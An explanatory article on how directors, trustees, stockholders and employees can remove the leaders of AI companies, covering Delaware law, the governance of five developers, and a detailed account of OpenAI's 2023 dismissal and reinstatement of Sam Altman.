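# How insiders can challenge or remove the leaders of AI companies

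## Who can remove the head of an AI company

Corporate governance is the set of rules that determine who runs a company, whom they answer to and how others can replace them. In most industries it interests mainly investors, but it has drawn wider attention in artificial intelligence because a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build the most capable systems. At each of them, a chief executive and a few colleagues decide what to train, how carefully to test it and when to release it. When Anthropic explained in 2023 why it had departed from the usual company form, it pointed to harms, from economic disruption to threats to national security, that fall on people who have no contract with an AI developer and so cannot bargain over them. Ordinary company law gives those people no say in who runs the firm.

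Some insiders have a say in removing the head of an AI company. Insiders here are people with a formal role in the company or its governing bodies (employees, executives, directors and trustees). How much say each has depends on their place in a chain of appointments.

### The chain of appointment

Stockholders elect the board of directors, which chooses, oversees and can dismiss the chief executive. The chief executive hires the other managers and, through them, the staff. A nonprofit has no stockholders, so its members elect the directors, or the directors choose their own successors. In a few companies, a group of trustees holds a special share that lets it elect some of the directors.

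An engineer's job carries no formal power over the chief executive, who is higher in the chain of authority. Insiders can gain that power by also holding a higher position. A director can vote on whether to keep the chief executive, and a trustee may be able to replace the directors. An employee who owns voting shares can vote as a stockholder, and under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter VII. Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, several such employees can sign an agreement to vote their shares together.

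Directors and stockholders of a Delaware company also have rights to inspect its records, which matters to anyone trying to build a case against a leader, but employees without shares have no such right. A director can examine records for any purpose reasonably related to the job, and a company that objects has to prove the purpose improper. A stockholder has to make a sworn demand in good faith that describes the purpose and the records with some precision, and can go to court if the company refuses or does not reply within five business days.

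### Delaware's default rules

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, whose law sets default rules. A company can change many of these rules in its charter (the certificate of incorporation, which fixes share classes and voting rights) and some in its bylaws, which are internal rules that rank below the charter.

A board of directors can dismiss a chief executive fairly easily. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, a majority of the directors makes a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of seven, four directors can hold a meeting and three of them can carry the vote, unless the charter or bylaws require more. The board doesn't need proof of misconduct or stockholder approval, but it must hold a meeting unless every director consents to act in writing. A charter can also give some directors more votes than others, so a majority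 of the directors may not hold a majority of the votes.

Stockholders usually cannot bypass the board and fire the chief executive themselves. The law firm Hodgson Russ's *Gorman v. Salamone* describes a 2015 case of that name in which the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, struck down a bylaw that let stockholders remove officers. The court held that the bylaw would keep directors from doing one of their most important jobs. A company's charter can expressly reserve this power for stockholders, but a bylaw cannot. A bylaw giving employees a vote on their chief executive would presumably fail too, so the drafters would have to put that power in the charter.

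A board cannot remove one of its own directors, because only stockholders have that power. The Court of Chancery restated this rule in *Kurtz v. Holbrook* (2010), which Mondaq summarises. A chief executive who is also a director therefore loses the job but keeps the board seat and its vote until he or she resigns or the stockholders act.

Stockholders can remove a director with or without cause. Removal requires a majority of all the votes that could be cast, whereas election requires only more votes at the meeting than the other candidates. A company cannot raise the removal threshold much further in its bylaws. Vice Chancellor Glasscock of the same court rejected a bylaw that required two thirds of the voting power. If the board is staggered, meaning its directors serve overlapping terms of up to three years, stockholders need cause unless the charter says otherwise. Where the charter lets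 one class of shares elect certain directors, only that class can remove them without cause. Trustees who hold such a class can therefore remove those directors even if every other stockholder objects.

How fast stockholders can act depends on whether they use a special meeting or written consent. By default, only the board and anyone named in the charter or bylaws can call a special meeting (one outside the annual calendar), and the company must then give between 10 and 60 days' notice. Written consent is quicker. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 228. Consent of stockholders or members in lieu of meeting* (2024), holders of enough votes to pass a measure can do so by signing a document, with no meeting or prior notice, unless the charter rules this out. Foster (2019), writing in the *Yale Law Journal*, finds that the key difference between the two rights is that company bylaws can limit which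 stockholders may call a special meeting, and when and how they may do so, while boards have no similar way to restrict written consent.

All of these thresholds count votes, and a charter can give some shares more votes than others. Suppose a company has 100 shares and its founder owns 10 of them. If the founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, the founder has 100 of the 190 votes, or about 53%. The board can still dismiss the founder as chief executive, but the founder can then use a written consent to replace the directors responsible with others who will reverse the decision.

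In *Klaassen v. Allegro* (2013), a software company's board had replaced its chief executive, Eldon Klaassen, who held most of the voting power. He signed a consent that purported to remove two directors and fill their seats and a third that was vacant, and he asked Vice Chancellor Laster to declare that he was still chief executive. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld his dismissal in 2014, largely because he had gone along with it for months before objecting. A controlling stockholder who acted at once would have been in a stronger position, so a board that dismisses one may have very little time before being replaced.

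### Nonprofits and public benefit corporations

Two of the five companies use forms that alter parts of this picture, and the forms are easy to confuse.

A nonprofit has no owners. If it has members, they elect the governing body, with one vote each by default. If it has none, nobody outside the board can vote the directors out. OpenAI had a board of this kind in 2023, when its directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Confino (2023) reported in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* that Microsoft, which had put $13 billion into the company, learned of the decision a minute before the public did and had no board seat from which to contest it. The directors also removed the chair, Greg Brockman, from the board, which the directors of an ordinary stock corporation could not have done. Because it faces no stockholder vote, a nonprofit board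 is unusually free to act against a leader or to protect one.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose stockholders elect and remove directors in the usual way, but its directors have a different duty. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), directors of a conventional Delaware corporation may consider other people's interests only if doing so serves stockholders financially, while directors of a public benefit corporation must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter.

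The duty is hard to enforce. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to the public or to any other beneficiary, so neither can sue over the balance. Stockholders can sue if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. The $2 million threshold is much easier to meet at a company as large as Anthropic, which listed on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, valuing it at about $1.1 trillion on shares outstanding, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At that price, 2% of the company would cost about $22 billion, but $2 million would buy roughly 24,000 shares, which a few long-serving employees could plausibly hold between them.

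They would then have to win the case. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) describes the only ruling so far on these directors' duties, from July 2026. A private company needed money, and a committee of its board agreed to a financing that would raise two existing investors' combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued. The court dismissed the case under a safe harbour in the statute, which protects a director whose decision is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it.

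The public benefit corporation form is less helpful to someone who wants a leader gone than its name suggests. It lets directors dismiss a profitable but reckless chief executive without fearing that stockholders will sue over lost returns. It probably also protects directors who look into a complaint and decide to keep the chief executive, though a chief executive who voted on his or her own job would be unlikely to count as disinterested. Anthropic said in 2023 that the form permits directors to weigh the public's interests but makes them accountable only to stockholders. It gave this as its reason for adding the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect and remove directors.

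### The five parts of a trigger

A trigger is a rule under which a stated act by stated people, such as a vote or a petition, obliges a review or a removal vote to take place. Proposals for triggers often specify one or two features and leave the rest vague, so it helps to ask the same five questions of each:

1. Who may pull it?
2. How many of them does it take?
3. What does it start?
4. Who decides the outcome?
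5. Who can change the rule?

Stockholders can remove a director by written consent. Any stockholder with a vote may sign, and removal requires signatures from holders of a majority of the voting power. The stockholders who sign both start the removal and decide it. A company's charter can abolish written consent, and amending the charter generally takes a board resolution followed by a stockholder vote.

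A rule that let a third of a company's staff petition for an inquiry into the chief executive could be worthless unless it also settled who decides the outcome and who can change the rule. If the board decides the outcome and the chief executive's allies fill the board, the petition produces little more than a report. If the rule is in a bylaw that the directors can amend, they can repeal it when they hear that staff are collecting signatures. Delaware law prevents directors from repealing a few kinds of bylaw, such as one in which stockholders have set the vote needed to elect directors, but it doesn't protect a staff petition rule by default.

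The third question, what a trigger starts, distinguishes three powers that people often confuse. A power to remove ends someone's tenure. A power to force a review requires someone to examine the case and reach a decision, but doesn't determine what they decide. Delaware law has a modest version of this second power: when a company has gone 13 months without an annual meeting, any stockholder or director can ask the Court of Chancery to order one, and the voters may then re-elect the same board. A power only to report puts information in front of people who are free to ignore it, and most employees of most companies have no more power than this.

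Employees can influence who leads a company even when they have little formal power. After Altman's dismissal, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 750 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned and reinstated him, as Confino reported. No rule obliged the directors to respond, so the letter's force came from the threat to quit. Employees can make that threat with or without a formal trigger, and in this case they made it in support of the leader.

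### Five companies compared

Anthropic has the most complicated arrangement of the five. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, the trust elects a majority of the board, and a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* found the same division of control in the version amended on 2 November. NDTV Profit points out that the trust has to act through the directors to dismiss the chief executive.

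OpenAI's entry reflects its October 2025 restructuring. The entries for Google, Meta and SpaceX, which took over xAI in 2026, are based on the usual arrangement, in which the board can dismiss the chief executive and voting shareholders can replace the board. A clause in a company's charter could change this, as could the law of a state other than Delaware, such as Texas, where SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware in 2024.

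| Company | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who can replace those people | Formal part of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The board of OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, which appoints the directors | No known vote reserved for staff |
| Anthropic | The board | The Long-Term Benefit Trust for four of seven directors; for the others, stockholders, among whom the co-founders have 50.1% of the vote | A special share class with votes on "certain limited matters" |
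| Google DeepMind | The management of its parent, Alphabet; Alphabet's board can dismiss Alphabet's own chief executive | Alphabet's stockholders, among whom the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the votes | No known vote reserved for staff |
| Meta | The board | Stockholders, among whom the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, holds most of the votes | No known vote reserved for staff |
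| xAI/SpaceX | SpaceX's board, unless its charter puts the power elsewhere | Stockholders, with power concentrated in the chief executive, Elon Musk | No known vote reserved for staff |

Power has been concentrated in Musk's hands since SpaceX's public offering in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. At Meta, and by that account at SpaceX, the head of the company has the most say over who sits on the board that could dismiss him. At OpenAI and Anthropic, a body outside the leadership chooses most or all of the directors, so whether the board would remove the company's head depends heavily on how independent that body is in practice.

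Only Anthropic's staff have voting shares of their own, and how much influence those votes give them is debatable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust. If he is right, employees could use their votes to help weaken an outside check on the leadership, but only with the founders' agreement.

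## OpenAI, November 2023: a chief executive removed and restored in five days

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board, which answered to no stockholders, announced that it had dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. On 21 November it agreed to reinstate him, and three of the four directors who had removed him gave up their seats. Nearly everyone who debates who should be able to remove the head of an AI company cites this case, often to support opposite conclusions.

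Much of the detail emerged in sworn testimony for a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competitor, brought against the company. The witnesses were recalling events from about two or more years earlier, and some had money at stake. Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist who wrote the main complaint against Altman, still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified in October 2025, and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers.

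### How the complaints reached the directors

The board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, who was the company's president and chaired the board. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

Much of the evidence against Altman came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who was not a director. She had first tried complaining to Altman himself. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that she wrote a list of criticisms of his management in September 2022 and apparently shared it with him. She objected to constant changes of priority and asked him to bring his concerns to her directly rather than let her hear them from others. In later, harsher testimony,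 reported in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), she described Altman as telling different people opposite things and setting executives against one another.

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had discussed it with Murati "for a long time", 97.9 WEVE reported from the trial. He had lacked the votes, and he testified in 2025 that he had been waiting for a board on which most members were not obviously friendly with Altman. A series of departures eventually produced such a board. Even then, he needed the votes of all three outside directors, because Altman and Brockman would presumably vote together. Four directors were also the default quorum for a board of six.

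According to Fortune (2026), Toner testified that the decision began in part when Sutskever confided his worries about Altman. By Sutskever's account, the outside directors then asked him for supporting screenshots, a request he thought had most likely come from D'Angelo. On the first page of a 52-page memo, he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of undermining his executives. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman. He sent the Altman memo only to the three outside directors, as a disappearing email, because he feared it would leak. He did not send it to Altman because he believed Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away if he knew about them.

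OpenAI's lawyer exposed an obvious weakness in the memo when she questioned Sutskever. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and he had checked very little of what she told him. For example, he had written that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this, relaying a conversation with another OpenAI executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He had suggested people for the directors to interview, but didn't know whether anyone had interviewed them. Asked whether relying on second-hand knowledge had been a mistake, he said such knowledge could be useful but was "an invitation for further investigation".

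Besides the memo, the directors had their own conversations with Murati, which Toner said were a significant factor in their decision. They also had complaints of their own. Field lists allegations that Altman lied or left things out about OpenAI's safety processes, his stake in the company's start-up fund and the release of products such as ChatGPT. Shivon Zilis, a former director who now works for one of Musk's companies, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about OpenAI releasing ChatGPT without telling the directors, as Khaleej Times reported.

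Relations on the board were already poor. In October 2023 Toner had published an article that, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. He thought it was close to obviously inappropriate for an OpenAI director to do this. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported her leaving. Within weeks he voted with her to dismiss Altman.

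### The decision

Field reports that on 16 November the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and named Murati interim chief executive. By default, all six directors would have had to sign for the board to act without a meeting, so the four presumably held one too. They also removed Brockman from the board but meant to keep him as president.

OpenAI (2023) announced the change the next day, effective immediately. In a statement quoted by O'Brien (2023), the board said that a review had found that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications" with the directors, and that they no longer had confidence in his ability to lead. They gave no example of anything he had hidden.

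Hardly anyone outside the group knew in advance, and staff had no warning. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, testified that he learned of the decision when someone pulled him out of a meeting, according to The Wealth Advisor. Brockman did not know of his fellow directors' plan either, and he resigned the same day (Fortune, 2024). By that evening, The Information had reported three more departures, including that of the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

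Sutskever had badly misjudged how the staff would react. He testified that he had not expected them to cheer, but had not expected them to feel strongly either way.

### From Saturday to Tuesday

By Saturday 18 November, Nadella had Microsoft's lawyers preparing paperwork for a new company that could take in Altman's team, according to trial documents described by California Insider. Sutskever recalled that the directors also considered a proposal that weekend to merge OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have run the combined company. He was very unhappy about the proposal and found the other directors more open to it, though he could not say which side had suggested it. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

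The directors also met OpenAI's executives, who told them that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever remembered it, Toner answered that allowing the company to be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. He testified that he could imagine agreeing with her in extreme circumstances, but that at that point his answer was definitely no.

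On Sunday 19 November the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* dates Murati's tenure from 17 to 19 November and notes that she spent it pushing to bring Altman and Brockman back. The directors had thus replaced Altman with someone who did not support their decision to remove him. Field reports that at one point Altman texted Murati to ask whether D'Angelo knew that she had rehired him, and she replied that he did.

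Murati and Altman exchanged 78 messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. She told him that the directors had explained all their reasons to her, were convinced that he could not be chief executive, and didn't care if everyone quit. In a statement that Sunday, the board stood by its decision and accused Altman of undermining its ability to supervise the company.

By Monday 20 November, Nadella had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and every other OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them. In their letter demanding Altman's return, the employees named the new Microsoft subsidiary as the place they would go. They complained that the way the directors had dismissed him had endangered the company's work, and they objected to the replacement of Murati, who was the first to sign. More than 700 of about 770 employees (roughly 91%) signed, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026),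 a Chinese account of a Bloomberg report. Field puts the final number above 750 (roughly 97%).

Sutskever signed too. Early that morning Murati texted Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, that the board was close to resigning, citing Sutskever's signature as the reason for her confidence. But with Altman and Brockman gone, four directors remained, and Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo could still outvote Sutskever. They had the legal right to stay and to keep Altman out, but if the employees had carried out their threat, the board would have had very little left to govern.

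On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to rehire both men, ending Shear's two days as interim chief executive. Under the settlement, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board and D'Angelo stayed (The Letter Two, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Resumes Board Role Amid New Appointments, Probe Conclusion*, 2024). Bret Taylor, who became chair, and the economist Larry Summers joined him.

Altman got his job back but did not immediately regain his seat on the board. He had, however, had a say in who would oversee him. In a text to Murati, he wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree on new members, and that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo the proposed arrangement did not work.

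### What WilmerHale found

Taylor and Summers formed a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023 to review what had happened. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including members of the former board, and went through more than 30,000 documents. The directors had not carried out such an investigation in November, so it took place after Altman was back in charge.

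In March 2024 OpenAI released a few paragraphs summarising the findings but, as OODA Loop (2024) noted, did not publish the report itself. WilmerHale criticised the former directors for acting on a shortened timetable, without telling important stakeholders in advance, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns.

The firm found that the directors' statement of 17 November had accurately described their decision and their reasons, and that they had acted within their broad discretion. It concluded that they had believed the dismissal would ease problems in the company's management and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust between the directors and Altman, not to concerns about the safety or security of products, the speed of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors,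 customers and partners.

The firm found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", which means only that the directors were not obliged to dismiss him. Hardly any conduct would oblige a board to dismiss its chief executive. The published summary does not settle whether dismissing him was a reasonable choice.

The special committee recommended that the board endorse the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman, and the board expressed full confidence in both. Taylor and Summers had got their seats through the settlement that brought Altman back, so they were awkwardly placed to judge whether he should have returned. There is no sign that they misused their position. Sutskever said under oath that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, though he had been too far removed from the investigation to assess it. Because the report is unpublished, outsiders cannot check whether the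 evidence supported the committee's recommendation.

Altman rejoined the board in March 2024 along with three new directors. The board also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline that employees and contractors can use to report concerns, but not to force a review.

### What witnesses said under oath

OpenAI's exit agreements had discouraged many former employees from criticising the company, and the public knew little about the dismissal beyond the board's statement and WilmerHale's summary. Musk's lawsuit revealed far more, although it was about a different complaint, that Altman and Brockman had "stole[n] a charity" by moving OpenAI towards a for-profit structure. According to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026), he asked the court to remove both men from their posts, make OpenAI pay more than $130 billion to its nonprofit arm and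 undo the company's restructuring.

In recorded testimony at the trial in Oakland in spring 2026, Toner said that no single act had led to the dismissal. She said the directors had seen "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to their oversight, Fortune reported. A former director who had voted to remove Altman blamed his deceptions for a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*).

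Murati gave the most specific example. She testified that Altman once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release, and she said he had not been telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Sutskever's memo apparently included the same episode, but he admitted in 2025 that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had wanted it to.

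Murati's account seems to conflict with WilmerHale's finding that safety concerns did not cause the dismissal, but both could be true. Directors may have no complaint about a product's safety and still object to a chief executive who misleads people about how the company checked it. Murati described her concerns as entirely about management. The evidence fits a board that had stopped believing its chief executive much better than one trying to stop a dangerous product.

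The trial ended without a ruling on whether the former directors had been right about Altman. On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed his claims, and Musk said he would appeal, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* notes that the jury never considered whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the nonprofit's mission.

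### Why the removal failed

The simplest explanation is that the directors handled it badly. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. Nadella said he could not get clear answers about the directors' reasons and thought the affair was "amateur city", as Courthouse News reported. Murati, who had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, testified that their handling had caused "complete and utter chaos", according to Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’*. The employees who signed the letter also made the process one of their main complaints.

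The directors' silence about their reasons probably turned many employees against them, but it can't explain why Murati wanted Altman back. She had supplied much of the directors' evidence, and by early Monday she had heard their whole case. She wanted him back because she thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" without him. In June 2026, she told a Bloomberg conference that the company would probably have broken up if she had not acted quickly.

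The lack of a successor who would defend the decision may have done more damage than the vague statement. Toner testified that Murati had not wanted to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" the dismissal. The directors were counting on Murati to do that. Toner complained that Murati never told her team how much her evidence had contributed to the decision, and that "she didn't realize that she was the wind". Employees saw Murati, one of Altman's most senior colleagues, campaigning for his return and had no way of knowing that she had helped make the case against him.

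The directors had a reason for secrecy, since Sutskever expected Altman to stop the discussions if he heard of them. That might justify not telling Altman and Microsoft until the vote, but it doesn't explain why the directors had no detailed account of their reasons ready the next day, or why they appointed an interim chief executive without making sure that she would support them.

Loyalty to Altman was part of the revolt. Brockman and the three who left with him on the first day quit before Microsoft had offered anyone a job, and hundreds of employees posted hearts online to show that they wanted Altman back. But people could sign the letter without feeling any affection for him. Murati signed it despite having serious complaints about his leadership, and so did Sutskever, who had wanted him gone for at least a year. Employees could also see which colleagues had joined the online campaign,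 and some may have signed the letter because it would have been uncomfortable not to. A secret ballot might well have produced a smaller majority.

Staff also had a financial reason to want the crisis over. OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell some of their shares to outside investors, and a collapse would have put that sale at risk. This motive is plausible for nearly everyone who held shares, but the testimony contains little direct evidence of it. Sutskever, one of the few people asked, said he had not been worried about losing his stake. Microsoft seems to have expected that moving the team would be expensive. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring over Altman and others. If all of that had been split evenly among OpenAI's 770 employees, each would have received about $38 million.

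Microsoft's offer strengthened the staff's threat to leave. Without it, employees could still have left, and Murati testified that Google DeepMind and Musk's companies were trying to recruit them. But they would have scattered across several employers, and each would have had to decide without knowing what the others would do. Microsoft offered to keep them together under the same leader, so they could threaten to leave as a group without giving up much. Nadella denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman, but by his own account, which The American Bazaar reports, he wanted to help Altman return as leader because he feared that employees would leave en masse and hurt both companies.

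The best-supported explanation for Altman's return is a combination of the board's poor preparation and Microsoft's offer. Because the directors had prepared poorly, they had no allies inside the company, even among people who shared their view of Altman. Microsoft's offer then made it believable that nearly all the staff would leave. Loyalty and money probably added signatures, but nobody has shown how many. If Murati reported them correctly, the directors said they would accept losing the staff, but they gave way about a day later. Most of them evidently decided that control of a company without its staff was not worth keeping, despite what Toner had told the executives about the mission.

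We can't tell from a single case how much each cause mattered, because they all arose within the same few days. To learn whether a fuller explanation would have kept the staff from turning against the directors, we would need a similar dismissal in which the directors gave their reasons at once and a rich partner still offered to hire everyone. There has been no such dismissal at an AI company of comparable size. The case is also weak evidence about how employees behave in general. These employees defended a popular leader whose departure threatened their jobs and savings, after a decision in which they had no part. They might have reacted differently to a chief executive who had ignored their warnings, or at a company whose staff no competitor could afford to hire all at once.

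## The view that an independent board should hold the power

Many people concluded from the events of November 2023 that OpenAI had the wrong directors, but that a board should still decide whether a chief executive stays. OpenAI acted on this view when it rebuilt its board, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware adopted much of it when they reviewed the company's restructuring in 2025. A White House agreement of September 2026 also relies on boards, but to oversee safety controls rather than chief executives.

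### The case for directors

Directors are the only insiders who combine the power to dismiss a chief executive, the right to examine the company's records and legal duties. Engineers may know far more than directors about how their team tested a model, but each engineer sees only part of the company.

Directors can also investigate a complaint privately. If an executive accuses the chief executive of lying, the accusation may be true, or the executive may be trying to get the job. Directors can compare the accusation with documents, hear the other side and, if it is unfounded, drop the matter without most of the company learning of it. A petition or a staff vote would spread the accusation before anyone had checked it.

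On this view, OpenAI's directors in 2023 had enough power but prepared badly. With the same legal rights, a better board could have checked its evidence and found a successor who would defend the decision. The remedy is to choose directors who owe the leader nothing and to give them information that doesn't come through the leader.

The argument is weaker on the threat of mass resignation, because no board can make employees stay, though a careful one might have persuaded more of OpenAI's staff.

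### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI restructured in October 2025 on terms it had agreed with the two attorneys general. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) details OpenAI's commitments. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, which develops and sells the models. The foundation received about 26% of the company, then worth about $130 billion, according to KPBS (2025). Microsoft, employees and other investors hold the rest. The foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, Class N, which lets the foundation's board appoint every director of the company, regardless of the size of the foundation's stake.

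If some directors wanted to remove Altman, the simplest way would be for the company's board to dismiss him. If that board refused, the foundation's board could replace the company's directors with others who would. OpenAI's *Our structure* states that the foundation can replace them at any time. The memorandum describes the foundation's power to appoint directors as "sole" but doesn't use that word for its power to remove them, so stockholders may also have some right of removal. Even then, the foundation would choose the replacements.

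The difficulty is that nearly the same people sit on both boards. After the restructuring, the foundation's board had eight members, including Altman, D'Angelo and the chair, Bret Taylor. All but one, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board.

The attorneys general asked for slightly more separation. One condition in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) is that within a year at least two foundation directors would have no seat on the company's board. In July 2026 OpenAI increased the overlap by adding two more people to both boards, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY (Dina, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, 2026).

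In September, with the deadline approaching, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. He had led research at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend. He attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. His appointment appears to meet Delaware's condition. It is less clear whether it meets California's, which requires "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) besides Kolter. "Current" could mean someone who was already on the board when OpenAI signed.

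If nobody has left, the foundation's board now has 11 members, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. Two directors out of 11 may look like a token number, but they could decide a close case. Imagine that all nine company directors vote on dismissing Altman and he survives by five votes to four, his own included. The four could then take the matter to the foundation's board, where Kolter and Christiano could join them and replace the company's directors by six votes to five. If only three company directors wanted him gone, the two extra votes would not be enough. (This assumes that both boards decide by simple majority.)

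OpenAI's undertakings make it fairly hard for the company to escape the foundation's control on its own. With limited exceptions, the company needs the foundation's written approval to give any other shares a vote on directors. It also needs approval for charter changes that would particularly harm the foundation as holder of the Class N shares. Before the foundation agrees to give up its sole right to appoint directors, it must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice. This gives the state time to object or go to court, but the memorandum doesn't give the state a veto, and it doesn't stop the foundation's board from giving up the Class N shares altogether.

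A stock market listing could test these terms. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted an S-1 registration statement, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*. The company had made no final decision on timing, according to Wehner (2026) in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. Because the filing is confidential, outsiders cannot read it to see whether the foundation would keep its powers after a listing. If it did, new stockholders could not choose the company's directors.

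### A committee that can stop a release

The foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee with a narrower power that doesn't involve removing anyone. The committee can order safeguards, up to halting a model's release, even when the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. When OpenAI (2024) set up the committee, its job was to make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of the four directors leading it. Under the 2025 undertakings, its chair, currently Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board. Kolter can attend all meetings of that board and its committees, and he receives the information that the company's directors regularly receive.

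At the Musk trial in May 2026, Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested two release delays. He said that its requests for more data had also held up other releases, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain, a group of lawyers and advocates who opposed the restructuring, called the testimony encouraging in its compliance review (2026) but noted that OpenAI has not disclosed when or why the committee intervened. The group's praise carries some weight because it had reason to look for failures. Its earlier *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) had called the final terms a substantial improvement on the company's first proposal.

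Stopping a release is much less disruptive than dismissing a chief executive, and it may be enough to address a particular danger. Directors can also expect to get this decision right fairly often, because they are judging a model's test results and not a colleague's character. But the committee cannot remove a leader who misleads it. Its members would have to persuade the rest of the foundation's board to do so.

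OpenAI also agreed that its directors would consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' returns, on safety and security matters. This would protect directors who dismissed a chief executive for insisting on a dangerous release. It might not have covered the 2023 dismissal, which WilmerHale attributed to a loss of trust. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it separates safety matters from management matters. It is therefore unclear whether the rule would apply if a chief executive lied to directors about a safety review.

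### How a complaint reaches a director

These powers help only if directors learn that something is wrong. In 2023, OpenAI's directors learned much of what they knew because Sutskever and Murati chose to talk to them. Executives with more to lose might have kept quiet.

Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, proposed internal audit as a more regular source of information in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's risk management works. They report to the board, usually through its audit committee, and are independent of the executives whose work they examine. Many large companies in other industries already have them. At an AI developer, they might discover that a team had skipped a required test and tell the directors, even if the team's managers didn't want them to.

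Schuett also suggests that internal auditors could be a contact point for whistleblowers. A complaint about the chief executive would then presumably go to the auditors and on to the audit committee, bypassing the chief executive's office. Schuett acknowledges that auditors slow a company down, that senior managers can capture them, and that they are useful only if they can recognise bad practice. Capture is the most serious of these problems here, because an auditor whose pay and promotion depend on the chief executive has an obvious reason to be lenient. The board would therefore need to control the head auditor's appointment, pay and dismissal.

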